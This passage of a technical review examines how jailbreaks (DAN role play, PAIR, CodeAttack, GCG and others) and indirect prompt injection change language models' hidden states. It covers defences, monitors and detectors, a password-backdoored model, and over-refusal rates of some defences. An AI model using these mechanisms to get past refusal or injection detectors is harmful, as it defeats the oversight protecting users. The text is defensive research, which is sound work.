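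Reblitz-Richardson avoided this problem by comparing two directions at the same template token, one for refusal and one for whether the model is about to approve or disapprove of something morally. The cosine similarity between them was 0.10 in OLMo 3 7B, 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.32 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Unrelated directions in such a narrow space could easily reach 0.41 to 0.51 by chance, so the comparison found no link, though it could have missed a weak one.

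The measured link between refusal and harm also depends on the choice of prompts. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B on harmful and harmless prompts, with and without alarming words, using 120 of each kind. The model refused every harmful prompt, even without alarming words, but it also refused 59% of the harmless prompts that contained them. A refusal direction computed from data with many such mistaken refusals partly reflects alarming vocabulary, so it will look less related to harm than it normally is.

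Harmfulness also may not be a single direction. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness varied more across risk categories than refusal did. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1* reports that different kinds of harm occupy related regions but do not converge on one direction. If a jailbreak changes the apparent topic of a request, its projection onto an average harmfulness direction may fall even though the model still represents another kind of harm.

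Refusal may still depend on harm when the cosines are low, because a change along one direction can alter a perpendicular one in later layers, as it did with the refusal directions described earlier. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo 3 by taking 42 matched pairs of requests and patching increasingly large parts of the model's representation of moral content from one request into the other. The model's moral judgements kept changing as the patches grew, but the effect on refusal soon levelled off at what a single harmfulness direction could produce. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on harm, though about three quarters of what influenced it lay outside the moral content that the study measured. In Llama, refusal responded to a broader range of moral content than in OLMo.

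Because refusal normally depends on the model's harm signal, a jailbreak can work in at least two ways. It can weaken that signal, or it can leave the signal intact and prevent it from leading to refusal.

### Which jailbreaks lower which signal

Chua and colleagues looked for both possibilities in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They computed directions for harmfulness and refusal from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and measured both at the same two places as Zhao and colleagues. They tested successful prompts from three attacks: DAN ("do anything now"), which asks the model to play a character without rules; PAIR, which rewrites prompts automatically; and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task for the model to complete.

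| Attack | Harmfulness in Llama | Refusal in Llama | Result in Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | Both fairly high, near plain harmful requests |
| PAIR | Below harmless prompts | High | Both fairly high, but further from plain harmful requests than DAN |
| CodeAttack | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts | Both near harmless prompts |

The Llama results come from layer 27, but the pattern held across a range of layers. The results suggest that different jailbreaks interrupt the process at different points. In Qwen, the difference between DAN and PAIR was much smaller, and only CodeAttack stood out clearly.

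PAIR is the hardest case to explain. If its prompts left the refusal signal high, it isn't clear why Llama complied. The result also seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Yu and colleagues that successful PAIR prompts moved the hidden states of three other models against the refusal direction. The two findings could both be true if PAIR lowers the signal compared with the plain request but leaves it well above the level of harmless prompts. Comparing the plain request and its rewrite in the same model and layer would test this explanation. The findings might also differ because the studies used different models, or because layer 27 is close to the output of a 32-layer network.

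The fall in the harmfulness signal under PAIR also has two possible explanations. Rewriting may disguise a harmful request, or it may make the request milder, in which case a lower signal would be correct. Having people rate how harmful the rewritten requests are, without seeing the model's answers, would help separate these cases.

The last token of a CodeAttack prompt may be part of the code, some distance from any harmful words. A low harm signal there could mean that the model never registered the request as harmful, or that it did so at other tokens and little of that information reached the last one. The last token is a much better place to measure when the prompt ends with the request.

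Chua and colleagues found some evidence that models register the harm once they start answering. They computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of answers. Once the models started complying with DAN and PAIR prompts, their hidden states resembled those for other harmful answers. The resemblance was weaker for CodeAttack, but the hidden states were still distinguishable from those for harmless answers.

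### Training the signals to rise together

If some jailbreaks leave one signal high while lowering the other, training the model to raise both on harmful input should make it more resistant. This is the idea behind HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling). Let p be the cosine between the hidden state and the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, and q the cosine with the refusal direction at the template token. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

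penalty = max(0, 0.5 − p) + max(0, 0.5 − q)

A prompt with p = 0.6 and q = 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the refusal term. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is max(0, p) + max(0, q), which pushes both signals down. A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two other terms train the model to refuse harmful requests in words and to keep its predictions on harmless requests close to the original model's.

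Chua and colleagues applied the penalties in up to four layers and recomputed the directions every 200 steps. The next table compares the result with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The attack scores are a judge's average ratings, rescaled so that 0 means a clear refusal and 1 means full compliance, so they aren't percentages of successful attacks. The average covers PAIR, CodeAttack, PAP (a persuasion attack) and DeepInception (which uses nested fiction).

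| Model and test | Original | Refusal training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, average of four attacks | 0.430 | 0.157 | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CodeAttack only | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safe requests refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, average of four attacks | 0.632 | 0.257 | 0.133 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CodeAttack only | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, safe requests refused | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

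HARC made the models more resistant to attacks and less likely to refuse safe requests that sound dangerous. Average scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. A competing method, RepBend, lowered the attack scores further on both models, but it did so by refusing 88% of the safe requests on Llama and all of them on Qwen.

The penalties contributed to the improvement. With only the other two terms, the average over PAIR, PAP and CodeAttack was 0.233 on Llama and 0.400 on Qwen, and adding the penalties reduced it to 0.120 and 0.173. Applying the penalties to the prompt alone worked about as well against attacks, or slightly better on Qwen. Applying them to the answer as well mainly reduced refusals of safe requests.

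HARC's penalty raises both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal on harmful input and lowers both on harmless input. Despite the method's name, no term makes one signal depend on the other, but the two directions were more closely aligned in the chosen layers after training. None of the tested variants raised only the refusal signal, so we can't tell whether a stronger refusal signal would have been enough on its own.

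The changes in the hidden states fit the measurements made before training. After HARC, DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests, but CodeAttack prompts stayed near the harmless ones. Chua and colleagues explain that CodeAttack gives the penalties almost no signal to amplify. That can't fully explain the results, since HARC still reduced the CodeAttack score from 0.688 to 0.242 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Chua and colleagues didn't test the defence against attackers who know about it. Someone with access to the weights could also undo it by training the model on about 160 harmful examples.

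### Matching the accounts to the attacks

The idea that the model registers harm but doesn't refuse fits optimised suffixes best. A suffix can't change the hidden states of the request before it, so any harm signal formed by the end of the request must remain. The suffix can only change how that signal affects later tokens. This is consistent with the evidence that suffixes suppress the refusal direction at the template tokens.

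Role play seems to work in a similar way, though the evidence is less certain. DAN prompts lowered refusal and left harmfulness high in Llama, and the "evil confidant" prompt jailbroke Qwen 14B with little change in Ball and colleagues' harmfulness measure. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) found that a compliant persona controls whether Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse. This may explain why role play works, since a prompt that changes the persona could prevent a refusal without hiding what the user wants.

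Rewritten requests are the most likely to fit the other account, in which the request looks harmless. PAIR lowered the harmfulness signal in Llama, as expected of an attack that replaces the harmful wording, but did not clearly lower it in Qwen 2.5. Most persuasion prompts still registered as harmful in Qwen2. The outcome probably depends on how much of the original meaning the rewriting keeps, which can vary between prompts made by the same method.

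For requests disguised as code, the harmfulness and refusal signals are both low before the answer starts, so it is plausible that the model fails to recognise the harm. The same is true of prompts that hide a harmful question among harmless tasks, although for these prompts Ball and colleagues' measure can't separate harmfulness from refusal. In both cases, measuring the harmfulness signal at the tokens of the harmful question as well as at the end of the prompt would show whether the signal never formed or formed and then faded.

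## How the shift develops while the model answers

A reading at the last prompt token captures the model's state before it has written anything. An answer can run to hundreds of tokens, and the model computes new hidden states for each of them. It may open with "Sure" and then decline, or start by repeating the task and become harmful only later. The answer also contains evidence that the prompt may have hidden. An attacker can disguise a request as code, but if the attack works, the harmful content usually appears in the answer, where later tokens can attend to it. (A single reading can also miss evidence spread over earlier tokens of the prompt, as Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, found.)

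Hidden states in the answer are harder to interpret, however, because complying and refusing answers contain different tokens. The hidden states for "Here is" would differ from those for "I'm sorry" for that reason alone. These differences can still help detect harmful answers, even though they may result from the model's compliance rather than cause it. In a small test for an undergraduate thesis, Xu used hidden states from the first few answer tokens to block 11 of 14 harmful answers while leaving all 50 harmless ones intact.

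### Separating harmful from harmless answers

Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue in *Bleeding Pathways* that models get worse at distinguishing harmful from harmless content as they write. The first version of the study, *Align in Depth* (2025), describes the measurements in detail.

Researchers gave models harmful answers written in advance and computed the probability of each successive token. The first token was the least likely, and the probabilities rose steeply after it. The safety-trained Llama 3 8B assigned the second through eighth tokens about the same probability as the version without safety training did. In this test, safety training had mainly made harmful answers less likely to start.

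The researchers then trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 3 8B to distinguish harmful requests from harmless rewrites of them. The requests were either plain or disguised by one of two attacks, CodeAttack or DRA. DRA disguises the harmful request and has the model reconstruct it. The harmful and harmless versions had the same disguise, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the attack. At the last prompt token, accuracy was nearly perfect for plain requests but only around 80% for disguised ones.

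To follow the signal through the answer, Zhang and colleagues trained a new probe for every layer and token position. They compared harmful answers with harmless answers to the rewritten requests, under the same two attacks and a third, FLRT. FLRT searches automatically for long prompts with the help of a copy of the model trained to answer harmfully.

The harmful details started after about 16 tokens with FLRT, 44 with DRA and 187 with CodeAttack. Until then, the model was mostly restating the task or copying code. In the original models, the probes became less accurate at separating the two kinds of answer once the details appeared. The 2025 version plots this decline but gives no figure for its speed.

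This may be why CodeAttack answers looked less like other harmful answers when Chua and colleagues compared them. The 32 tokens they measured may have contained only copied code.

The decline could occur even if the model still represents the harm just as clearly, because answers to the same attack diverge as they get longer. They begin in much the same way, so a probe for the tenth token is trained on similar words in every example. By the hundredth token, one answer may have reached a verb and another a comma, which makes the probe's task harder. Training probes to separate two harmless topics at the same positions would show how much of the decline comes from this divergence.

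### Training the model to recover partway through

Zhang and colleagues built a defence called DeepAlign to keep the two kinds of answer apart. During training, the model reads a harmful request, the opening of a harmful answer, and then a safe answer on a related subject. Let h be its hidden state at one token, b the original model's hidden state for the same text, and s the original model's hidden state at the corresponding token of a harmless dialogue. The training penalty is

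penalty = −α × cosine(h, s − b) at the end of the harmful opening − β × cosine(h, s − b) in the safe answer

The numbers α and β set the weight of each part, and both cosines are averages over tokens. Lowering the penalty turns h towards s − b, the direction from the harmful state to the harmless one. Another term keeps the hidden states for harmless dialogues close to their original values.

The table compares DeepAlign with Circuit Breaker, an earlier defence that pushes hidden states for harmful dialogues away from their original values without specifying what the new values should be. CipherChat asks for answers in a cipher, and SCAV edits the model's hidden states directly.

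| Llama 3 8B | No defence | Circuit Breaker | DeepAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack success | 89.8% | 45.2% | 0% |
| DRA success | 93.7% | 0% | 0% |
| CipherChat success | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG success | 30.2% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| FLRT success | 94.6% | 81.0% | 6.0% |
| SCAV success | 66.9% | 59.2% | 7.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 11.9% | 53.7% | 10.1% |

DeepAlign has its largest advantage on CodeAttack, FLRT and SCAV, and it didn't make the model refuse more harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues aimed FLRT at the layers the defence had changed, at most 7% of attacks on Llama 3 succeeded. In the later version of the study, success rates were similarly low for nine attacks, and performance on standard tasks fell by less than 1%.

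The part of the penalty that corrects the hidden states after a harmful opening was essential to resisting attacks. Without it, CodeAttack succeeded on 86% of requests and FLRT on 96%, and probes separated harmful from harmless answers less well. These results fit the claim that poor separability lets attacks succeed, but they don't prove it, because the same training also makes safe continuations more likely.

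### Following the balance between complying and refusing

*Bleeding Pathways* requires access to hidden states. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, instead use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Their method, Temporal Logit Observability (TLO), uses one list of words and phrases typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and another typical of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "I can't". They split each list into tokens and average the ten highest logits from it. At step t, the margin is

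Sₜ = average compliance logit − average refusal logit

The margin is the average for the compliance tokens minus the average for the refusal tokens, so averages of 14 and 11 give a margin of 3. S₀ is the margin at the last prompt token. The later values come from successive steps of the answer, and S̄ is their average.

Park and colleagues ran three attacks (GCG, DeepInception and a manipulation spread over several turns) on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using 60 harmful requests for each combination of attack and model. The average margin S₀ was positive for all 12 combinations, even the two in which 95% of attacks failed, so a positive margin doesn't mean that the model will comply.

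To compare models, Park and colleagues rescaled the margins, using 60 harmless requests presented in the same attack format:

relative position = (successful attacks − all harmful requests) / (harmless requests − all harmful requests)

Each term is an average margin. A value of 0 means that successful attacks have the same average margin as all harmful requests under that attack, and 1 means that they have the same average margin as harmless requests. Applying the formula to S₀ gives the first coordinate of a point in a plane, and applying it to S̄ gives the second. With DeepInception on Llama, for example, the average S₀ was 4.43 for all harmful requests, 6.50 for harmless ones and about 5.15 for successful attacks. The first coordinate is therefore (5.15 − 4.43) / (6.50 − 4.43), or about 0.35.

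Three combinations with similar success rates ended up at different points:

| Model and attack | Success rate | Before the answer | During the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DeepInception | 55.0% | 0.35 | 0.84 |
| Mistral, GCG | 56.7% | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Qwen, DeepInception | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The first two have almost the same position before the answer but are 1.01 apart on the plane because of changes that occur while the model answers. A measurement at the last prompt token would not have shown this difference.

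However, the distance partly depends on the harmless requests used for scaling. With GCG suffixes on Mistral, harmless requests had a lower average margin during the answer (−0.52) than harmful ones (0.16), which reverses the scale. Successful attacks had a higher margin than the average harmful request in both combinations, but the reversal makes one coordinate positive and the other negative. Without it, the distance would be about 0.67.

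Smaller distances may be mostly noise. For example, Llama and Qwen under DeepInception are 0.57 apart, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 1.03. A distance can't be negative, so random variation alone would produce a positive value. An interval above zero therefore doesn't show that two points differ.

The plane also gives little information about attacks that nearly always succeed. If a is the success rate, the numerator equals (1 − a) times the difference between successful and failed attacks, so at a success rate of 80% only a fifth of that difference remains.

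### How much the first few tokens add

Park and colleagues also tested whether the margin predicts success, using the AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 is guessing). Over all 720 attacks, the AUC was 0.680 for S₀, 0.771 for the average over the first five answer tokens, and 0.784 for the time until the margin first fell below zero. The margin started positive but had a negative average during the answer in 40.0% of failed attacks, compared with 7.7% of successful ones.

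Most of this improvement disappears when the AUC is computed separately for each model and attack and then averaged, which gives 0.705 for S₀, 0.717 for the first five tokens and 0.679 for the crossing time. The pooled figures are higher partly because some models and attacks have both higher success rates and different margins. The average over the whole answer has a higher AUC (0.750), but by the end of the answer any refusal is already in the text.

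The margin was mostly consistent with hidden-state measurements. Park and colleagues computed a refusal direction at half the depth of each model. They then projected the hidden states from the last prompt token and the first few answer tokens onto that direction. A higher margin should go with a lower projection, and it did in 10 of the 12 combinations. The correlation was −0.70 or stronger for all three attacks on Llama, but no stronger than −0.50 on Mistral and Gemma. On Llama, the margin usually changed one token before the projection, probably because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next hidden state.

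Qwen was the exception. The correlation had the wrong sign for DeepInception and the multi-turn attack, and it averaged about zero over the three attacks. With GCG, the margin predicted success hardly better than guessing. Park and colleagues attribute the problem to their fixed word lists, and lists adapted to the model recovered more of the signal. The refusal direction could also contribute, since the best layer for measuring it varies by model.

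As a practical test, they replaced an answer with a refusal if its margin stayed positive for the first five tokens. This cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, with no false alarms on ordinary harmless requests. If the rule worked exactly as described, every answer to those ordinary requests must have had a negative margin at some point in the first five tokens, so a negative margin can't simply mean refusal. The benefit was very uneven. DeepInception's success rate on Mistral fell from 80% to 0, but the rule stopped no multi-turn attacks on any model. It also blocked 46% of harmless requests written in an attack format, so it may partly be detecting the format. Also requiring a sign of harm at S₀ reduced these false alarms to 12.6%.

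### Scoring a whole model without generating answers

Testing a model by attacking it, known as red-teaming, is slow because the model has to answer every attack and a judge has to assess the answers. In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to rank models by safety without generating any answers. They feed in complete dialogues written in advance and record the hidden state at the last prompt token before each assistant reply. The readings therefore form a series across turns rather than a trajectory through one answer. For single prompts, they build a similar series by adding the text in stages.

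They use four kinds of dialogue: harmless conversations, plain harmful requests repeated over several turns, jailbreaks, and the same jailbreaks with every assistant reply replaced by a refusal. PCA on the harmless dialogues gives a flat region that contains most of their variation. For any hidden state h, let r be the vector from the nearest point of that region to h, and let m be the movement to the next hidden state. The turning angle is

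angle = arccos((m · r) / (‖m‖ ‖r‖))

An angle below 90° means the dialogue is moving further from the harmless region. Suppose the region is the horizontal axis and the hidden state moves from (2, 1) to (3, 2). Then r = (0, 1), m = (1, 1) and the angle between them is 45°. A move to (3, 1) would give 90°.

Lin and colleagues divide each trajectory into slices and compare the distributions of angles for two kinds of dialogue in each slice. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Let D(X, Y) be the sum of these divergences over all slices. The safety score is

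score = ½ × D(jailbreak, harmless) / D(plain harmful, harmless) + ½ × (smallest slice / largest slice)

The second fraction uses the divergences between the jailbreak and refusal dialogues. A model scores well if jailbreaks move it away from harmless behaviour about as much as plain harmful requests do, and if jailbreak and refusal dialogues stay distinct throughout. In the jailbreaks that Lin and colleagues followed, the difference between jailbreak and refusal dialogues rose in the middle of the dialogue and fell sharply towards the end. The probability of refusal words rose and fell similarly, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.70 depending on the layers. Interpreting this difference isn't straightforward, because the two kinds of dialogue contain different assistant replies and would produce different hidden states in almost any model.

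### How well the score matches red-teaming

Lin and colleagues compared their ranking of more than 40 models with results from about 20 red-teaming methods. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. They report strong agreement, which weakened slightly as they included more models, and estimate that their method used under 1% of the computation red-teaming required. They measured computation in tokens and counted processing a whole example as generating one token, so they probably overstate the saving.

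The individual results in the paper's appendix don't show such strong agreement. Ranking 35 models by the average of their two listed indicators and comparing that order with their red-teaming scores gives a τ of only about 0.1. Llama 3 8B has the lowest average but the third-highest red-teaming score. The table may contain errors, since two models with different red-teaming results have identical indicators. Even so, the mismatch makes it risky to use the score in place of red-teaming.

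The ranking also depends on which dialogues are used, and rankings from different collections of jailbreaks agreed with an average τ of 0.54. The score may be more useful for tracking one model through training. When Lin and colleagues trained models to give safer answers, the difference between jailbreak and refusal dialogues changed before the refusal rate did in 74% of cases, but it was not a clear early sign of changes in the rate of unsafe answers.

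### What each method adds to a single reading

| Method | Access needed | What it measures | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes in *Bleeding Pathways* | Hidden states at every answer token; weights for the defence | How well a linear boundary separates harmful from harmless answers | Whether the signal lasts once the harmful details begin |
| TLO | Logits for the listed tokens at every step | Balance between words of compliance and refusal | When a refusal starts to form, if it does |
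| N-GLARE | Hidden states before each reply; no generated answers | Movement away from harmless dialogues over several turns | A comparison between models or stages of training |

TLO needs the least access, but it still needs more than the 20 highest logits at each step, so it cannot be used through many commercial interfaces. The probes are best suited to attacks such as CodeAttack, where a measurement at the last prompt token or in the first five answer tokens comes long before any harmful detail. But if the measurement is meant to stop the attack, waiting for that detail means the user may already have received part of the answer.

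## The shape of whole sets of hidden states

The measures described so far compare one hidden state with another, or with a chosen direction. Researchers can also collect the hidden states of thousands of prompts at the same layer and token and treat them as a cloud of points. An attack may change the cloud's shape, for example by moving the points apart or gathering them into clusters. Measuring the shape doesn't require choosing a direction in advance. This is useful for indirect prompt injection, where there may be no refusal to suppress.

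### Clusters and loops in a cloud of points

Persistent homology records the distances at which the points of a cloud join up. For example, suppose four points lie on a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and any two are connected if they are no more than a distance ε apart. At ε = 0 there are four separate clusters. As ε grows, the points at 0 and 1 merge at ε = 1, the point at 3 joins them at ε = 2, and the point at 7 joins at ε = 4.

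The method also records loops. Suppose four points are the corners of a square with sides of length 1. At ε = 1, they connect along the sides and form a loop around a hole. Whenever three points are all connected to one another, the method fills in the triangle between them. At ε = √2 (about 1.41), the diagonals connect too, and the triangles fill the hole. The loop lasts from 1 to about 1.41, so its lifetime is about 0.41.

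A cloud of thousands of hidden states gives thousands of merging distances and many loops, so researchers summarise them with counts, averages and similar statistics. One of these is persistent entropy. If pᵢ is the share of the total length that comes from item i, then

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

For the merging distances 1, 2 and 4, the shares are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the entropy is 0.96. Three equal distances would give 1.10, the maximum for three distances. A low entropy means that a few clusters or loops last much longer than the rest.

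Doubling every vector doubles all the distances. The four points would merge at 2, 4 and 8, and the square's loop would last from 2 to 2.83. The number of loops and the entropy would stay the same. Later merging can therefore mean that the hidden states are more varied, or only that they are longer.

### The TaskTracker data

The main study of this kind uses data from TaskTracker, a detector for indirect prompt injection. To build it, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (*Get my drift?*, 2024) paired users' tasks, such as answering a question, with retrieved texts. Some texts were clean, and others were poisoned with an instruction the user had not given. They recorded the last token's hidden state after the model read only the user's task, and again after it read the task and the text. The detector uses the difference between these two states.

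A linear probe separated clean from poisoned texts with an AUC above 0.99 at the best layer of each of six models, which had 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For both readings, the researchers had added an instruction to the prompt telling the model to list every request it was about to carry out. Probes on Mistral 7B did just as well without this instruction, which could easily have made an extra request show up in the hidden state.

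The early layers seem to respond mainly to whether a question has been added. In one test on Phi-3 3.8B, a small model from Microsoft, the poisoned texts contained an instruction to answer a question about the passage. When the clean texts contained no such question, the AUC was 0.98 at the first layer and 0.999 at the eighth. When the clean texts contained the same question as a natural part of the text ("you may be wondering..."), the AUC fell to 0.62 and 0.58 at those layers. From the sixteenth layer on, it was about 0.99 or higher even with the question in the clean texts, so the later layers also distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that is only mentioned.

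Injections that resemble the user's own request may be harder to detect. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) reports that TaskTracker's accuracy fell to about 71% in such cases. But when the user and the attacker both asked Phi-3 for translations, into different languages, Abdelnabi and colleagues measured an AUC of at least 0.98 in every layer they tested. The probe's training data had included translation tasks, however. AUC also measures something different from accuracy, since a detector can rank examples well and still have low accuracy if its threshold is badly placed.

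Abdelnabi and colleagues also checked whether the shift depends on the attack's success. They let three models answer the poisoned prompts and had GPT-4 judge whether each response carried out the injected task, refused it or showed no sign of noticing it. They then measured how far the hidden state had moved from the user's task, using a distance learned from the training data. The average distances were similar for all three outcomes. That suits a detector, which should flag an injection whether or not it works, but the measure does little to explain why some injections succeed.

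### Later merging and fewer loops

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) applied persistent homology to the same six models and to TaskTracker's test set of more than 62,000 examples. The paper first appeared in May 2025, and a revised version appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026.

Persistent homology is too slow to run on tens of thousands of points at once, so for each of five layers the researchers drew 64 random samples of 4,096 hidden states from the clean prompts and 64 from the poisoned ones. They reduced each sample to 41 numbers. Thirty-five of these are statistics, such as the mean and the median, of five quantities: the distance at which clusters merge, the distances at which loops form and close, the loops' lifetimes, and the ratio of forming to closing distance. The other six are the number, total length and entropy of the clusters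 and of the loops. After removing numbers that were largely redundant, the researchers trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) to label each sample as clean or poisoned.

The classifier made no mistakes on the test samples in any model or layer. Its most important inputs were the average merging distance and the number of loops. In a typical poisoned cloud, clusters merge at larger distances and there are fewer loops, which last longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern "topological compression". The compression is in the number of separate features, since the poisoned clouds are more spread out than the clean ones.

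| Model | Clusters merge later | Fewer loops | Loops last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | Yes | Yes, except at layer 32 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Yes | Yes | Yes, except at layer 32 |
| Phi-3 14B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | Varies by layer | Yes |

The difference reverses at layer 32 of Phi-3 3.8B and Mixtral. The paper's detailed figures also show a very weak pattern at the start of some networks. At layer 1 of Mistral, the poisoned clouds had only about four fewer loops on average, and the loops had almost exactly the same lifetime. The gap grew to 119 loops by layer 8 and 166 by layer 32.

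The merging distances and lifetimes are Euclidean, so longer vectors could produce two of the three signs without any change in shape. The number of loops would not change if every vector grew by the same factor. Fay and colleagues also measured the angles between the TaskTracker difference vectors, and these angles don't depend on the vectors' length. In the deeper layers, the vectors for poisoned prompts usually pointed in more varied directions than those for clean prompts, so the greater spread is probably not due only to length. In the middle layers of Llama 3 70B, however, the vectors for poisoned prompts pointed in less varied directions.

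The paper describes the pattern as a general mark of adversarial influence, partly because the researchers also looked for it in models with a backdoor. They had trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer hazardous-knowledge questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. In Llama, loops formed at larger distances without the password in all five layers measured. In Mistral, this was true only in the first two layers, and the other three showed the reverse. The difference was by far the largest at the last layer. The classifier still separated the two states perfectly, but it relied on different signs in different layers. The results support the claim that both kinds of manipulation change the cloud's shape, but not that they change it in the same way.

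### What the perfect accuracy means

Fay and colleagues' classifier labels samples of 4,096 prompts each, and large samples make small differences easy to detect. Suppose some quantity is, on average, a tenth of a standard deviation higher in poisoned prompts. A classifier using that quantity would label single prompts correctly about 52% of the time. The average over 4,096 prompts has a standard deviation 64 times smaller, so a classifier using the average would label samples correctly more than 99.9% of the time. A perfect score on samples therefore doesn't mean that the method could recognise a single poisoned prompt.

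The samples must also overlap. Fay and colleagues drew 64 samples of 4,096 prompts from each class, but the test set contains only 31,134 prompts per class, enough for seven samples with no overlap. Two samples from the same class would share about 540 prompts on average. The researchers assigned 70% of the samples to training and the rest to testing, and they don't describe any step to keep the same prompts from appearing in both groups. With about 45 training samples per class, roughly 99.8% of the hidden states in a test sample would also appear in at least one training sample. The test accuracy therefore measures how well the classifier works on this collection of prompts, and its accuracy on new prompts may differ.

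Overlap between samples can't be the whole explanation, though. At layers 16 and 32 of Mistral, accuracy was perfect with 30 samples per class of only 100 hidden states each, and samples that small share almost no prompts. The clouds of hidden states do differ in this dataset, but the injected instructions may not be the only reason.

One likely cause is the text around the instructions. In TaskTracker's test set, the clean texts come from HotPotQA, whose questions usually come with several paragraphs, while most of the poisoned texts come from SQuAD, whose questions come with only one. This difference doesn't help TaskTracker's own probes, because Abdelnabi and colleagues trained them on SQuAD texts for both classes. But Fay and colleagues trained and tested within the test set, so their classifier could have learned to tell the two collections apart.

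Their comparison with ordinary linear classifiers makes this more plausible. The classifiers labelled individual prompts, using Mistral's hidden states for 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned prompts.

| Layer | Linear discriminant | Support vector machine | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 88.8% | 87.0% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 16, 24 and 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After one layer, a model has extracted little of a text's meaning, so 99.5% accuracy at that layer may reflect surface differences such as length, format or source. TaskTracker's probe, which was trained on other texts, had an AUC of only 0.70 at the same layer of the same model.

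Fay and colleagues note that persistent homology generally did better than the linear methods, especially in early layers. But the linear classifiers had the harder task of labelling one prompt at a time. A method that is right on 87% of single prompts would almost never mislabel a sample of 4,096 by majority vote. Fay and colleagues say they are more interested in describing the difference than in accuracy, and persistent homology does describe it in a way that a linear classifier doesn't.

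The variety of the injections could also explain part of that description. The poisoned prompts contain programming tasks, harmful questions and long jailbreaks, placed at the beginning, middle or end of the text. More varied prompts would tend to give a more spread-out cloud of hidden states even if the model ignored every injection. To test this, researchers could take clean texts from the same source and insert equally varied sentences that contain no instructions.

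Fay and colleagues ran a further test using attacks from a public competition called LLMail-Inject, some of which were written to evade TaskTracker. At layer 16 of Mistral, the attack cloud had 4 loops and the clean cloud had 12. The median merging distance was higher for the attacks (58.9 against 56.1), but the mean was lower (51.7 against 55.4). The clean cloud was also larger, with 64 clusters at the start against 50 in the attack cloud. A smaller cloud usually has fewer loops and wider gaps, so a convincing comparison would need equal numbers of points. A language model had also written the clean emails, which may have made them more uniform than attacks written by many different people.

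### Executed, refused and ignored injections

Persistent homology describes a whole sample, so it can't show whether a particular injection worked. For this, Fay and colleagues used a measure of the region around each prompt, the **local dispersion ratio**. They took a prompt's TaskTracker difference vector, found its 30 nearest neighbours, and applied PCA to them. If λ₁ is the variance along the first principal component, λ₂ the variance along the second, and so on, then

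local dispersion ratio = (λ₂ + λ₃ + …) / λ₁

Variances of 4, 2 and 2 give a ratio of 1, while variances of 6, 1 and 1 give 0.33. A low ratio means the neighbours lie mostly along one line.

In the early layers, clean prompts had the higher ratio. Around layer 16, the order often reversed. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers also plotted the injections the model executed, refused and ignored separately. In the middle layers, executed and ignored injections had higher ratios than clean prompts, and refused injections had lower ones. Fay and colleagues suggest that the model uses more of its capacity for instructions it is working on and shuts down those it refuses.

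This part of the study bears most directly on whether attacks succeed, but it doesn't clearly separate successful attacks from failed ones. Ignored injections fail, as refused ones do, yet their ratio resembles that of executed injections. It is also hard to see why a model would devote extra capacity to an instruction it ignores. A simpler explanation for the low ratio of refused injections could be that models mostly refuse harmful requests, which may be more alike than a mixture of programming tasks and ordinary questions. Comparing executed and refused versions of the same injection would remove that difference.

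The measurement also has problems. The researchers chose 30 neighbours because that number gave the largest difference between clean and poisoned prompts, which tends to exaggerate the difference. As a control, they split the clean prompts in two and found almost no difference between the halves, as expected. But when they randomly split a mixture of clean and poisoned prompts, the halves differed systematically. Random halves of the same mixture should not do so, which suggests a fault in the procedure or in how the researchers formed the groups, although they interpret the result as support for the measure.

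*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) describes a newer detector that tracks how the ranking of a prompt's nearest harmless neighbours changes from layer to layer. Because the detector uses this ranking rather than raw distances, doubling the length of every vector in a layer would not affect it. It also needs no jailbreak examples for training.

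### Clouds made from a single prompt

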